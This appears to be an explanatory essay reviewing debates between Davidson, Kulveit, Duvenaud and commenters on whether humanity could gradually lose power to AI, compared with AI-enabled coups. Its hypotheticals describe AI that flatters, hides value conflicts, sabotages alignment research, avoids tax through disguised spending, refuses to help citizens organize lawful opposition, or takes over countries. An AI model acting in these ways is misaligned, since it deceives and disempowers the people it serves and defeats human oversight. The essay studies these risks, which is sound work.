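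Another critic accepted that people might lose control to other people but thought a coup, propaganda or lobbying was much more likely to cause this than a lack of economic power. These dangers might also need different policies. The author answered that economic pressure can act quickly in a crisis, as when the world wars changed how states worked within a few years, and that leaders who see change coming may act before it arrives. He added that coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role.

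The critic replied that fast change and crises would help plotters at least as much, so it made more sense to work on coups directly. This seems right for some cases, such as the coup report's scenario of a secret military build-out. The plotters could act while most people still had jobs, and protecting those jobs would not stop them. The author's answer is stronger for democratic backsliding, because it takes years and strikes can obstruct it while the government still needs workers.

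Redistribution is the most common answer to the curse. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sets out the main proposals for sharing the gains with everyone, but leaves aside how the state would raise the money. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would choose to share on that scale. They cite the historical argument that large reductions in inequality have come only from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics.

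Docker raised pensioners as a counterexample, since society supports them even though they produce little. Drago answered that pensioners spent decades working and paying into the system, and that American workers won many of these protections through unrest around the time of the New Deal. His answer better explains how pensions began than why they continue. They probably continue in good part because pensioners vote. But a population with only its votes would, as he put it, be at the mercy of the next election.

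### Workshop Labs and after

After the series came out, Drago and Laine founded a company, Workshop Labs, to build part of the remedy. It set out to adapt AI models to each person's work using that person's data, such as the practical knowledge an employee picks up over years and never writes down. Drago thought AI companies needed this knowledge to automate the remaining jobs, and that workers should therefore keep it and profit from it. Workshop Labs planned to use encryption and secure hardware so that it could not itself sell the data to an employer or train a larger model on it.

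Docker asked how the company would avoid the path of OpenAI, which also began with a promise to spread the benefits of AI. Drago pointed to its legal form, a public benefit corporation with a mission to increase people's economic opportunity, and to privacy guarantees that wouldn't depend on anyone's good intentions. According to MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, Workshop Labs has since joined the AI developer Thinking Machines, where both founders are now members of technical staff. Their ideas fit the company's aims. In *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), Thinking Machines objects that a handful of places train most AI systems and then freeze them, and it promises tools that let people train their own models.

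Drago's biography at MATS describes the series as a study of how mass automation could drive "economic gradual disempowerment" and does not mention coups. The research program he and Laine run there has a similar emphasis, according to MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine* page. It looks for work in which people assisted by AI can keep outperforming AI alone. It also studies which technologies have concentrated or dispersed power in the past, and whether a slower transition to full automation would leave people with more power at the end.

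## Davidson's critique: would aligned AI still disempower everyone?

Tom Davidson, the lead author of the coup report, responded to the disempowerment paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He had spent a couple of days on the paper and called his notes very rough. Several people replied in the comments, including Jan Kulveit and at least one of his co-authors, and Davidson answered many of the replies. This discussion is the most direct exchange between the two groups.

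Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among some humans. He therefore sees it as a useful way of looking at these two familiar risks, not as an important risk of its own. He would change his mind only if someone described a scenario in which all humans lose power even though AI is well aligned, and showed that it is about as plausible as a coup or a takeover by power-seeking AI, but he hadn't heard of such a scenario.

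This objection applies to only part of the paper. Davidson accepts that states will have less reason to serve citizens whose work no longer matters, but he doubts that the people who own and run everything would lose out too.

### What Davidson accepted

Davidson praised Kulveit and colleagues' point about culture, that once AI does the work, a society could adopt a ruinous ideology without falling behind its rivals. He also liked the reminder that people could lose power without any AI trying to take it. He agreed that researchers should study the markets, cultures and governments around AI as well as the technology.

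Davidson found the argument much more convincing when he imagined most people losing power while a few owners and controllers of AI kept theirs. The result would resemble the aftermath of a coup, but nobody would have to plan it, because the elite could just let competition continue. He granted that this is a separate route to extreme power concentration, similar to the intelligence curse. He still worried more about coups, which he expected to concentrate power further.

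### His strongest case for the other side

Partway through the post, Davidson advised most readers to stop. He then tried to build the best scenario he could in which everyone loses.

The scenario starts with AI that is misaligned but doesn't seek power. About 20 companies in several rival blocs develop the leading models, and hundreds more adapt and sell them. The systems are useful, but they also pursue preferences that have no value to anyone. Firms that use them anyway pull ahead, and people adopt beliefs that excuse this. Some decide that an AI's wish to make paperclips deserves respect. Others take up successionism, the view that AI ought to succeed humanity, or say they don't care what happens in 20 years. Customers prefer AI that doesn't mention the problem, so companies sell them that. Careful people either stay out of the AI business and fall behind, or join it and slowly adopt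 their colleagues' beliefs. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent AI that diverts more than 99 percent of the value to its own ends.

Davidson called this coherent but doubted that culture would change so much. Big cultural changes often happen because an older generation dies off, which he didn't expect here. A commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with the people who make culture. Almost everyone would be in that position once AI took over their work. The commenter added that mass immigration also changes cultures, and that spending time with huge numbers of AI systems would have a similar effect. This is a good answer, since long lives preserve old opinions in a culture only if the people who hold them still have influence.

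Next, Davidson assumed that researchers had solved alignment. Companies could then build truthful AI, but flattering AI would sell better, and truthful AI would make its makers look bad. A company might not admit this even internally, in which case its owners and employees would lack honest advice too. A few people who cared about the truth might still find an honest AI and have it protect their share of the world's wealth. But that share would be under 1 percent, and everyone else would take their warnings as attacks. If humanity then voted on how to use the resources of space, the minority would lose.

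Davidson found this version more convincing than he expected. He still didn't think it posed a large risk, because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that honesty might well carry over to where they can't. Employees would also have strong reasons to keep a truthful model for themselves. So he thinks everyone could lose power to well-aligned AI, and his thesis is a judgment that this is much less likely than the alternatives.

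### What counts as aligned

Kulveit replied to Davidson that the debate needed a clearer definition of alignment. People commonly call an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts among the developer's wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. Kulveit thought AI could meet that standard and still disempower everyone. He accepted Davidson's thesis only under a far more demanding definition, such as AI that carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

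If a social media company's AI keeps users scrolling as the managers asked, it does what its developer wants, but nobody asked it to consider whether users would regret the lost hours. Kulveit expected AI inside large institutions to similarly serve the institution rather than any of the people it affects.

Davidson disagreed, but found the clarification useful. He said that if AI met the developer's standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. A commenter found this comparison odd, since AI that well behaved presumably wouldn't seek power either. Davidson agreed, and said he had meant that if gradual disempowerment were a danger only when AI met the standard, he would consider it a much smaller danger overall than power-seeking AI. He was less sure about AI that resolved its developer's conflicting wishes badly and hid this.

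They also disagreed about whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. Davidson thought that not doing so could be a grave mistake, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Aligned AI might pursue people's interests better than they could themselves, and in that sense give them more control. He compared leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. The comparison depends on which kind of alignment he has in mind. Parents decide for a ten-year-old because they care about the child, but AI that does what its developer wants may not care about anyone else.

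One of the paper's authors objected that relying on misalignment is an extremely weak condition, because current AI systems are not aligned and the race to build them already shows the dynamics the paper describes. The co-author also thought Davidson had set the bar too high by asking for a scenario as plausible as a coup, when it only had to be plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson conceded this and changed "the convincing versions" in his thesis to the "most convincing" ones.

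The co-author's deeper worry was the alignment tax, the performance that developers give up to make a system safe. Researchers might know how to align AI, but if aligned AI were slower or less capable, competitors would be tempted to do without it. The world would run on misaligned AI even though researchers had solved alignment. People might even knowingly build power-seeking AI and hand power to it. Davidson classifies these cases as misalignment, so they fit his thesis. But better alignment research alone would not prevent them, which is much of the point of "Gradual Disempowerment".

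Davidson had a further reason to doubt that mild misalignment would last. Millions of superintelligent systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans, could spend years on alignment research while people slowly lost influence. If the systems were reasonably well aligned initially, they would make progress, and each improvement would make the next one easier. If they sabotaged the research, the danger would again be power-seeking AI. They might do neither and just pursue whatever their training rewarded. Davidson thought people would probably notice this, though he admitted it might persist. His argument works only if someone pays for this research and uses the results, which the co-author doubted.

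Another commenter pointed out that the two dangers make each other worse. If the economy still needed people, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. Someone else added that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributed this to the governments' need for them. If that is right, a scenario can depend as much on people having become economically unnecessary as on misalignment.

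### Who would own the economy

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will lose economic influence when they stop earning wages. Davidson thought this argument was missing a step, because if nobody earns wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't obviously change that, since an investor can let AI manage a fortune unsupervised and still keep the proceeds. If AI systems did earn wages, developers could make so many more of them that their pay would fall to roughly the cost of running them. If their pay stayed high, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

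Kulveit took this to mean roughly that everyone would own index funds and the state would tax AI. He doubted that a fund could track an economy during radical technological change. He also pointed out that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people would have more to lose if the state failed them. Money collected in someone's name may also not be theirs to direct. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in about the 13th century. The king at that time had a large say in those customs and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say.

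Davidson replied that AI systems would invest for people, much as venture capitalists do now, and that property already depends completely on the state. A commenter answering for Kulveit said that losing property matters more to people who can't work. A pensioner who loses his pension may starve because, unlike a worker, he can't earn more money. This seems right, because even if the state's role in protecting property is the same before and after automation, most people today have wages to fall back on.

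The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, so they missed some of the biggest opportunities to build wealth. Duvenaud has made a similar point about the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, he also discussed how property rights could erode.

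But barriers to investment don't show that AI would get the money. Another commenter observed that these barriers would keep out AI systems at least as effectively as people. The reply was that a few AI systems inside successful companies might have access and could copy themselves to exploit it. The commenter still couldn't see why humans with the same access, and AI to help them, would fall behind. Davidson concluded that the barriers favor people who are allowed to make the best investments, at the expense of AI systems and everyone else. His argument is stronger on this point, because the evidence suggests that wealth would concentrate among humans.

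A hypothetical country illustrates each side's claims. It has a million people and $1 trillion of capital, which earns 10 percent a year. Nobody earns wages. Humans own all the capital, but 1 percent of them own 90 percent of it.

| Invented figures | Richest 1 percent | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Capital | $900 billion | $100 billion |
| Income per year | $90 billion | $10 billion |
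| Average income per person | $9 million | about $10,100 |

Davidson would say that humans have not lost economic power, since they, not AI, receive all of the income. Power has become very concentrated, because the average rich person gets nearly 900 times as much as the average person in the other group, but he expected this.

Kulveit would ask how much the 10,000 rich people decide. They may leave their investments to companies that AI runs, and they may have learned from AI what to want. He would also worry about everyone else, even under a generous government. If the government divided half of the rich group's income among the other 990,000 people, each would get about $45,500 more, for a total of nearly $55,600. They would be much better off, but more than 80 percent of their income would depend on the government continuing to pay it.

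Davidson's notes include a way to reduce that dependence. The state could tax AI to give everyone some money, and legally require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have their own income without redistribution every year. They would still need courts to protect their property, so this only partly answers Kulveit.

In a separate exchange about AI wages, a commenter asked Davidson why it would help humans if AI earned only enough to keep running, since monkeys would be no safer from human domination if humans multiplied until they were all poor. Davidson answered that such AI systems would spend everything on computing power and have nothing left to save, so their tastes wouldn't shape what the economy produced. He added that this economy would supply humans, whereas the human economy doesn't exist to supply monkeys. The commenter replied that the same reasoning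 would prove that companies can never grow, yet some earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, though he expected them to come close. He was also interested in the commenter's suggestion that AI systems could pass off their own consumption as business spending, which would tilt the economy toward their preferences and avoid tax.

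### Whether buyers can steer culture

Davidson accepted that AI would make most of the culture people consume. He thought people would still steer that culture through what they chose to buy, as long as they had the money. AI might exploit their weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does, but the victims would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. An ideology in favor of human extinction would no longer handicap the groups that produced it, but it would be hard to sell to wealthy people with a strong instinct to stay alive. He presented these arguments as reasons for doubt, not as proof that culture would be fine.

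Kulveit thought this was too much like economics. Economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but people get many of their preferences from culture, so whoever produces nearly all the culture strongly influences what people want to buy. He gave the example of Elon Musk, whose opinions he believes are influenced by anonymous right-wing accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for money, though Musk is more than ten million times as rich as they are. Kulveit also thought some of the ideas Musk had picked up were bad for Musk, so even the world's richest person couldn't be relied on to choose what was good for him.

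Davidson replied that such ideas had generally reduced Musk's influence, as his own account of copying the successful would predict. He also noted that humans would own the AI systems that made the culture. The commenter standing in for Kulveit asked why, then, humans already produce clickbait. The owners would often be shareholders in companies competing for attention, and each company would make whatever attracted the most. Ownership alone doesn't give anyone a reason to make culture that is good for its audience, and Davidson doesn't offer one in his reply.

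Another commenter compared AI's cultural influence with Voltaire's. The French court read him even though he was hostile to it, because very few writers were as witty and hardly any of those sided with the aristocracy. AI would make wit plentiful, so even if groups favoring human control paid for only 1 percent of the content and groups favoring AI paid for the rest, the 1 percent might be just as entertaining, and people could choose what they found more appealing. The commenter considered cultural persuasion a real danger, but hoped that in a free contest of ideas, humans would give up power only if that were the right choice.

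The Voltaire argument is strong if people start out preferring content that favors humans, but weaker if Kulveit is right that the other 99 percent would shape that preference. Kulveit's evidence is weak, because influence on one man's opinions doesn't show that culture could make a whole population want things that ruin it. Neither he nor Davidson changed his mind.

### Whether the three systems keep each other in order

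A co-author complained that Davidson had examined the economy in isolation, although one of the paper's main arguments was that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. The co-author most feared that society would come to believe it should give AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible, and worried less about people going without a basic income. Davidson had argued that people with money would keep their cultural influence. The co-author agreed that money and culture are closely linked, but said that both could go wrong together.

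Davidson asked why the three systems wouldn't reinforce each other in a good direction, since they start out good. He had gathered from the order of the paper that people would lose their economic power first, then their influence over culture and the state, so he had tried to show that the first step fails, which would protect the other two.

The idea of implicit alignment suggests an answer to his question. AI could weaken all three systems' dependence on people at about the same time, so it is only somewhat reassuring that they start out good. But they wouldn't necessarily turn bad. As Davidson says, people would still have property, votes and formal positions, which they could use to fix problems.

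Davidson made his largest concession in this dispute. He agreed that ordinary economic competition would shift culture in favor of handing decisions to AI, even if people kept their money. He thought the result would be disastrous if the AI were misaligned enough, and he thought it plausible that society should demand better alignment before handing over control. He preferred to describe the danger as competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI, but said he believed it was real.

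Davidson also wanted more concrete examples. He asked which harmful activities, such as huge emissions or an end to food production, people would have a strong incentive to pursue, and how strong that incentive would be. A commenter on the original LessWrong post by Kulveit and colleagues similarly thought the paper's discussion of rentier states was concrete enough, but that its scenarios and factual claims needed to be more concrete.

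### Whether AI advisers would warn people in time

Much of Davidson's case depends on people having truthful AI that can tell them they are losing power. Commenters debated this at length under the post by Kulveit and colleagues. One critic of the paper argued that gradual disempowerment wouldn't be an existential problem if researchers achieved single-single alignment, in which one AI system is aligned with one person. People would ask their AI what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and would reject any that it said would leave humans with no power. Shareholders and officials could also have AI representatives to look after their interests.

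One of the paper's authors replied that most AI is developed and deployed by organizations that try to preserve themselves and are much less aligned with people than they seem. A defender of the paper doubted that anyone was seriously trying to align AI with individuals, and imagined someone asking a polite, harmless AI for help. The AI would confirm that humans were losing power and that only a massive reform of government could stop it. But systems aligned with that government would supervise the AI, so it would decline to explain how to destabilize the government and offer mental health advice instead.

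That adviser warns its user honestly but doesn't help. The critic could say that it doesn't count, because it isn't aligned with a single person in the critic's sense. But companies and governments have good reasons to build AI with such limits. The coup report recommends AI that refuses to help people seize power, and if that refusal is badly designed, the AI might also refuse to help a citizen organize lawful opposition.

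AI might also be bad at foreseeing gradual disempowerment. The critic's position implies that if very capable AI couldn't foresee it, humans would have little hope of doing so. Another participant replied that AI might be superhuman at many profitable tasks but still poor at this one, because slow social change is hard to learn from training data and companies might have little incentive to teach AI about it.

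A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agreed that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to help people coordinate, but asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. Davidson thought this pointed to a real difference between disempowerment that makes the future much worse than it could have been and disempowerment that kills everyone. He found it more plausible that advisers would fail to give enough warning of the first.

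Advice also takes time. In the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a critic argued that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organization that waits hours or weeks for humans to decide won't survive. The critic did not object to letting aligned AI make the decisions, and said that what mattered was who got to spend the profits.

The other side replied with a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI compete, and only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible, while Team B adds the condition that its humans must be sure to stay in charge. Team A should win because its AI has fewer restrictions, but Team A's humans will then no longer be in power.

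The critic answered that team B's AI could seek power in the same way, as long as it let the humans decide how to use the resources in the long run. Keeping the humans alive would take very few resources, so if alignment were solved, team B would have almost an even chance of winning. If alignment weren't solved, team B would have to stop and work on it. The critic supposed that team B starts somewhere between three months behind and three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and spends one month on alignment. Team B then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a one in three chance. If the month's work has an even chance of succeeding, team B has a one in six chance of winning with its humans in control.

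That is a third of its original chance, but the critic didn't regard this as gradual disempowerment, because team B had failed to align its AI and team A had never cared about human control. The critic thought the real disagreement was over whether team B would face this disadvantage once or forever. The difference is large even in this small model. If team B had to stop for a month with each new generation of AI, no starting position in the critic's range would be enough to win after three such delays.

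Another commenter questioned whether supporting people would be cheap. Davidson estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1 percent of the world's economic output. The commenter called that a low bar and pointed out that investors would put their money into companies without human staff. Davidson agreed that all humans might quickly be out of work, but claimed only that some could keep control and afford to support the others. The commenter took this to mean that most people would lose control and a few would keep it, and asked whether anyone should be happy with perhaps one to three people holding power. Davidson had already said that a typical person shouldn't find this reassuring.

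## Davidson's critique: would the people in charge lose power too?

Davidson expects a few people to stay in charge, mainly because so few would have to agree. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he counts a handful of dominant countries, such as the United States and China, and a handful of leading AI companies, with dozens of people controlling them all. If researchers have solved alignment, those people can have truthful superintelligent assistants that warn them when a policy is leading to disaster. He doesn't see why they would still compete so hard, or let culture drift so far, that they lost power too.

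Davidson asked how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would end up powerless. He argued that they would want truthful AI and could get it, so they would see the loss coming. He found no explanation in Kulveit and colleagues' paper for why a state would start to work against even the people who formally control it.

### A game that leaders play repeatedly

Davidson thought these leaders could coordinate fairly easily, because governments can regulate companies and AI can help rivals reach agreements. He described their situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or exploit the other, and each does better by exploiting, whatever the other does. If they play repeatedly, cooperation can be stable, because a player who exploits the other loses the other's cooperation from then on.

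Suppose two leaders decide each year whether to limit what they hand over to AI or to race ahead. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A leader who races alone gets 5, and the other gets nothing. Both value each year's points at 97 percent of the previous year's. Neither has a reason to cheat, because holding back forever is worth 100 points to each of them, while racing alone for one year and then racing each other forever is worth about 37.

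That changes if a year's lead can become permanent. A leader with a permanent lead would collect 5 points every year, worth about 167 in total, so cheating would be worthwhile if the chance of a permanent lead were above about 48 percent. The coup report warns of this kind of lead, in which one AI project pulls far ahead of the rest. But even then, the failure of cooperation would produce extreme power concentration, as Davidson predicts, with at least one human leader still in power.

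In the worst case Davidson imagined, leaders would wait in a bunker, or as scanned copies of their brains, while their AI delegates fought a fierce economic or military contest. The leaders would then control whatever their delegates had won. This works only if the delegates answer to the leaders personally, which Kulveit doubted.

### Whom a government's AI would serve

Kulveit rejected the idea that dozens of people control states and large corporations. He thought the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the organization. For example, a chief executive who gave up the company's most profitable product on principle might soon lose their job. Kulveit and his co-authors assume that an institution's AI will likewise serve the institution's interests, whatever its human representatives want.

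Kulveit pressed Davidson to say who a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the American government and state in general, he argued, no human would have real power, and officials would just approve what the AI had decided. If it served particular people, such as the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship. Kulveit expected both the American state and its citizens to fight that.

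In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained why the resistance Kulveit expects might fail. A leader who wants to remove checks on his power today needs a broad coalition, so he has to offer supporters an ideology and plausible justifications. Some officials would refuse to carry out really awful surveillance. Trump had friction with the military when he wanted its help deterring protests. A leader would no longer face these limits if the government's AI obeyed him personally, which the coup report calls singular loyalty.

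Kulveit is probably right that Americans would resist, but they would need to do it before the government automated the jobs that give them leverage. Davidson's argument also implies that leaders are most secure when the machines obey them personally, and his own coup report is largely about how to prevent that.

In reply to Kulveit, Davidson asked what would make a government's AI serve the state rather than its leaders, and why those leaders wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that did serve the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. The commenter who replied on Kulveit's behalf didn't address these questions.

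The coup report suggests an answer to the first two. It calls for government AI to follow the law even against the head of state, and such a system would have to resist some attempts to change its goals. This also points to an option that Kulveit's two alternatives leave out. If a legislature, courts and a president each control part of what the AI may do, people command it collectively, though no single person does. They would need to understand the system well enough to use that control, and Kulveit would expect them to eventually approve whatever it proposed.

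Duvenaud described how the people in charge might lose power in *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He expects politicians to gradually become mouthpieces for systems like ChatGPT. This may even help at first, since good politicians already rely on advisers and AI could make them better at representing voters. He also doubts that law-abiding AI would solve much, because people would then fight over what the law says, including which groups anyone may criticize or organize against.

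Two of his Canadian examples bear on Davidson's third question. He thinks public health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns during the COVID pandemic, but the government needed people back at work. In 2025, New Brunswick banned walks in the woods because of the fire risk while still allowing industrial activity there. Both governments were trying to protect people, and economic need limited how far they went. An AI that sincerely pursued public safety could therefore take away a lot of freedom once the economy no longer needed people to move around.

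### Kings who became figureheads

Kulveit pointed out that British officials still do many things in the king's name, to show that formal power can outlast real power. Duvenaud uses the same example, saying that kings once had absolute power but Parliament, the free press and other institutions very gradually took over the important discussions and decisions.

A commenter on Davidson's post objected that British kings did not lose their power seamlessly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. His son Charles II regained the throne on stricter terms. James II then defied Parliament again and lost the throne to a man who agreed to give up most royal powers. British kings gave up the rest of their power peacefully only after American colonists had won independence by force and French revolutionaries had beheaded Louis XVI. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI systems violently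 taking over some countries while others surrendered, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

This is a good objection to using the monarchy as an example of a peaceful, gradual loss of power. It weakens Kulveit's narrower point less, since the British king kept his formal position but lost the power that went with it. But the kings lost to people who wanted power for themselves. If AI doesn't seek power, it is unclear who would take it from leaders as Parliament took it from the kings.

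Another commenter attributed the change to kings losing their usefulness. Medieval kings claimed absolute power but depended on wealthy landowners and nobles, who tolerated them because a royal court could settle disputes with relatively little bloodshed. The nobles could remove a king who became too unpopular. When kings began to acquire the absolute power they had always claimed, this reason for having them disappeared. The commenter added that Chinese lords and generals executed dozens of emperors who they believed had lost the Mandate of Heaven, the divine approval that justified an emperor's rule.

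On this account, kings fell because they needed other people. A king with an army of obedient machines would have been much harder to remove, so the fall of kings is a poor guide to what would happen to leaders who personally command their AI. It is a better guide for leaders whose AI serves the institution, because those leaders would still depend on something they don't control.

Whether the people in charge also lose power may matter less to everyone else than it seems. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he cares about whether the state's incentives match its citizens' interests, not really about whether a human or an AI is at the top, and that a human dictator who didn't need citizens would scare him too. A commenter on Davidson's post worried that such rulers could easily afford to keep humanity alive but might prefer to use the resources for something else, such as a simulation of humanity's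 greatest achievements. Davidson replied that supporting everyone alive would be extremely cheap, even if each person could have up to eight babies, though the limit would eventually have to be stricter. People's survival would still depend on the rulers being willing to pay for it.

### Why informed leaders might still fail

Davidson also tried to explain how coordination could fail. In his misaligned-AI scenario in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the elite is larger, with hundreds of senior AI staff, officials and company owners. They don't expect to die, so they have little selfish reason to stop AI from wasting the resources of space. Some think their rivals are so wicked that they reject deals that would help both sides. Davidson compared this to the conflicts between Israel and the Palestinians and between Russia and Ukraine.

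Checking promises is also hard. To confirm that another country's AI would keep an agreement, one country's AI would have to inspect all of that system's code and training data. The second country would refuse, fearing that the inspecting AI would pass what it learned to its own government. To rule that out, the second country would need to inspect the first country's AI, which raises the same problem. In Davidson's story, this lack of trust stops the countries from training a joint system. He still expected power to be more concentrated in reality than in the story, which would make coordination easier.

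Wiblin was more hopeful that rivals could build an AI that everyone could inspect and that would enforce a division of resources between them. Duvenaud wanted people to develop such tools, but worried that AI systems could use them more easily than humans could. People have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly. He expected coordination to improve as their influence shrank, but wasn't sure whether it would improve enough before they lost that influence.

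A co-author of the disempowerment paper replied to Davidson that it was quite easy to imagine leaders losing power. They might accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years, and then their AI takes over and does what it wants. The more people accept such deals, the harder it is for others to refuse, because anyone who wants power later has to stay competitive now. Davidson thought this still relied on misaligned AI, since otherwise the leaders could hand power to AI that represented their interests. The co-author disagreed, saying that circumstances can force people to choose between short-term and long-term goals.

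The repeated game doesn't protect against this bargain. The leaders in the earlier example valued each year at 97 percent of the year before, which made them patient enough to keep their agreement. At the same rate, a loss a hundred years away counts for only about 5 percent as much as a loss today. Davidson offers a partial answer. He expects people to know they will live very long lives and to become more careful once they are sure of an excellent quality of life. Someone who expects to be alive in 200 years has a personal reason to turn the bargain down.

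The same co-author noted that cooperation creates a bargaining problem because there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains. Suppose two powers would have 100 units between them if they cooperated, but 50 and 20 if they raced. An equal split gives each of them 50, so the stronger power gains nothing by cooperating. If each keeps what it would get by racing and they split the extra 30 units equally, they get 65 and 35. If they divide all 100 in proportion to what each would get by racing, they get about 71 and 29. Each side can defend the rule that favors it, and both gain from looking more dangerous before the talks begin.

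Duvenaud thinks elites can knowingly give up power, and he gave a historical example. He cited the researcher Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began educating its population in the 1700s. Armies of musketeers were becoming more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants, but they required better-educated citizens. The elites disliked giving ordinary people more power, but competition forced them to. Duvenaud thinks the same process could run in reverse.

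This supports his claim that competition can override what rulers want. It doesn't show that rulers would lose everything, since the Prussian elites gave up some power to other Prussians and kept the rest. Some theoretical work also supports Davidson's view that small numbers help. Duvenaud described a model presented in reply to a paper on how rivalry limits what states spend on their citizens' welfare. In that model, when there are only two powers, they can settle into a stable arrangement in which both still spend a lot on welfare.

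### Ten times less likely

Davidson guessed that scenarios in which technical alignment is solved but everyone still loses power are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He didn't calculate this figure, so it mainly shows how he ranks the dangers.

*What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Davidson, puts the likelihood of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years at about 10 percent. A tenth of that would be 1 percent. The comparison is loose, because a coup is only one way to concentrate power and gradual disempowerment could take longer than 30 years. Even 1 percent would justify some work on a permanent loss of human control, though perhaps not as much as coups do.

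Other writers rate the danger more highly, partly because they are estimating a different probability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls it a major part of the problem even in worlds that would have survived the other threats. Davidson's guess is for the combined chance that researchers solve alignment and humanity loses power anyway. If researchers had a one in five chance of solving alignment, an overall risk of 1 percent would mean a 5 percent risk in the worlds where they succeeded.

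Duvenaud told Wiblin there is a 70 to 80 percent chance that almost everything Duvenaud values will be gone by 2100. Wiblin had asked him to separate sudden from gradual disempowerment, but he gave only a total. That total can't be compared with Davidson's guess, but Duvenaud and Davidson clearly differ in how much they trust people to control competition.

### Handing decisions to aligned AI

Davidson's view that aligned AI should take over many decisions also affected his view of the paper's remedies. Kulveit and his co-authors warn that people may come to see human decision-making as inefficient or a security risk. Davidson thought this would be reasonable, and that it would probably be very bad to stop AI from replacing humans once there was strong evidence of deep alignment. Without that evidence he was more cautious, and wanted humans to ultimately own any company run entirely by AI.

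Duvenaud agrees with some of this. He told 80,000 Hours that in a good future, people will probably have handed over most decisions, as long as they would approve of how AI was running things if it asked them. Davidson compared human leaders to a ten-year-old, and Duvenaud similarly said that letting a human surgeon operate would eventually look like letting a child operate while visiting a parent's workplace. But he sees this as part of the danger, because even a society that loved humans would feel obliged to remove them from everything important, whether or not its institutions still served them.

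Davidson and Duvenaud disagree mainly about what people should know before they give up control. Davidson requires evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. Duvenaud would also want to know that the institutions using it will keep serving people who can no longer put pressure on them. Duvenaud's condition is harder to meet, but if Kulveit is right about whom institutional AI will serve, evidence about the AI alone won't be enough.

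Matthew Barnett went further than Davidson in a comment on the forum post by Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution and that few people think this was bad. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people, most of whom gained from the change. If all humans lost influence to AI systems, the comparison would work only if those systems had lives worth caring about. Duvenaud doubts that competition would produce such systems, because it selects for growth.

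### Whether the problem can wait

Davidson also argued that most work on gradual disempowerment could wait. By the time a coup or an AI takeover is visible, it may be too late to stop, and powerful people or AI systems will be fighting anyone who tries. Gradual disempowerment would be slow enough for people to understand what is happening, and by then they would have better AI to help. They would also have a very strong reason to act if everyone were about to lose everything.

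This assumes that people could tell they were being disempowered. Duvenaud compared people to a turkey that takes each meal as further evidence that the farmer is on its side. Deger Turan, Kulveit and others have been working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, and Duvenaud's account of it shows how hard disempowerment is to detect. He suggested tracking rates of sexually transmitted disease, which might fall because people had become isolated and were living in virtual reality, but could also fall because of a medical breakthrough. The human share of economic output seems a more direct measure, but it would become unreliable if hybrids of humans and AI started claiming to be human.

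People could also lose the means to respond while they wait. During the pandemic, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement drove to the capital and honked for weeks. Duvenaud argued that in future no one will have a big truck to protest with. Davidson considers coups urgent because resistance may fail once they are under way, and gradually losing the means to respond is a milder version of the same problem. Duvenaud also thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely end in a coup or some other fast takeover.

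Some preparation takes years. Duvenaud, Alec Radford and a few others are training a language model only on text written before about 1930 to test how well it predicts headlines from 1940. If a forecasting method works with this model, they can use it with a current one to predict the 2030s. Most of the work so far has been removing later text, which keeps getting into the training data and makes the test unreliable. Duvenaud hopes that leaders will find it easier to justify agreements that require sacrifices if a forecaster that everyone trusts predicts disaster without them.

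He doesn't reject Davidson's priorities completely, and he thinks research on sudden loss of control is still badly underfunded. He considers the slower problem even more neglected relative to its importance, but much harder to make progress on. That is a reason to do a modest amount of early work on measurement and forecasting, and to leave detailed policy until people know more.

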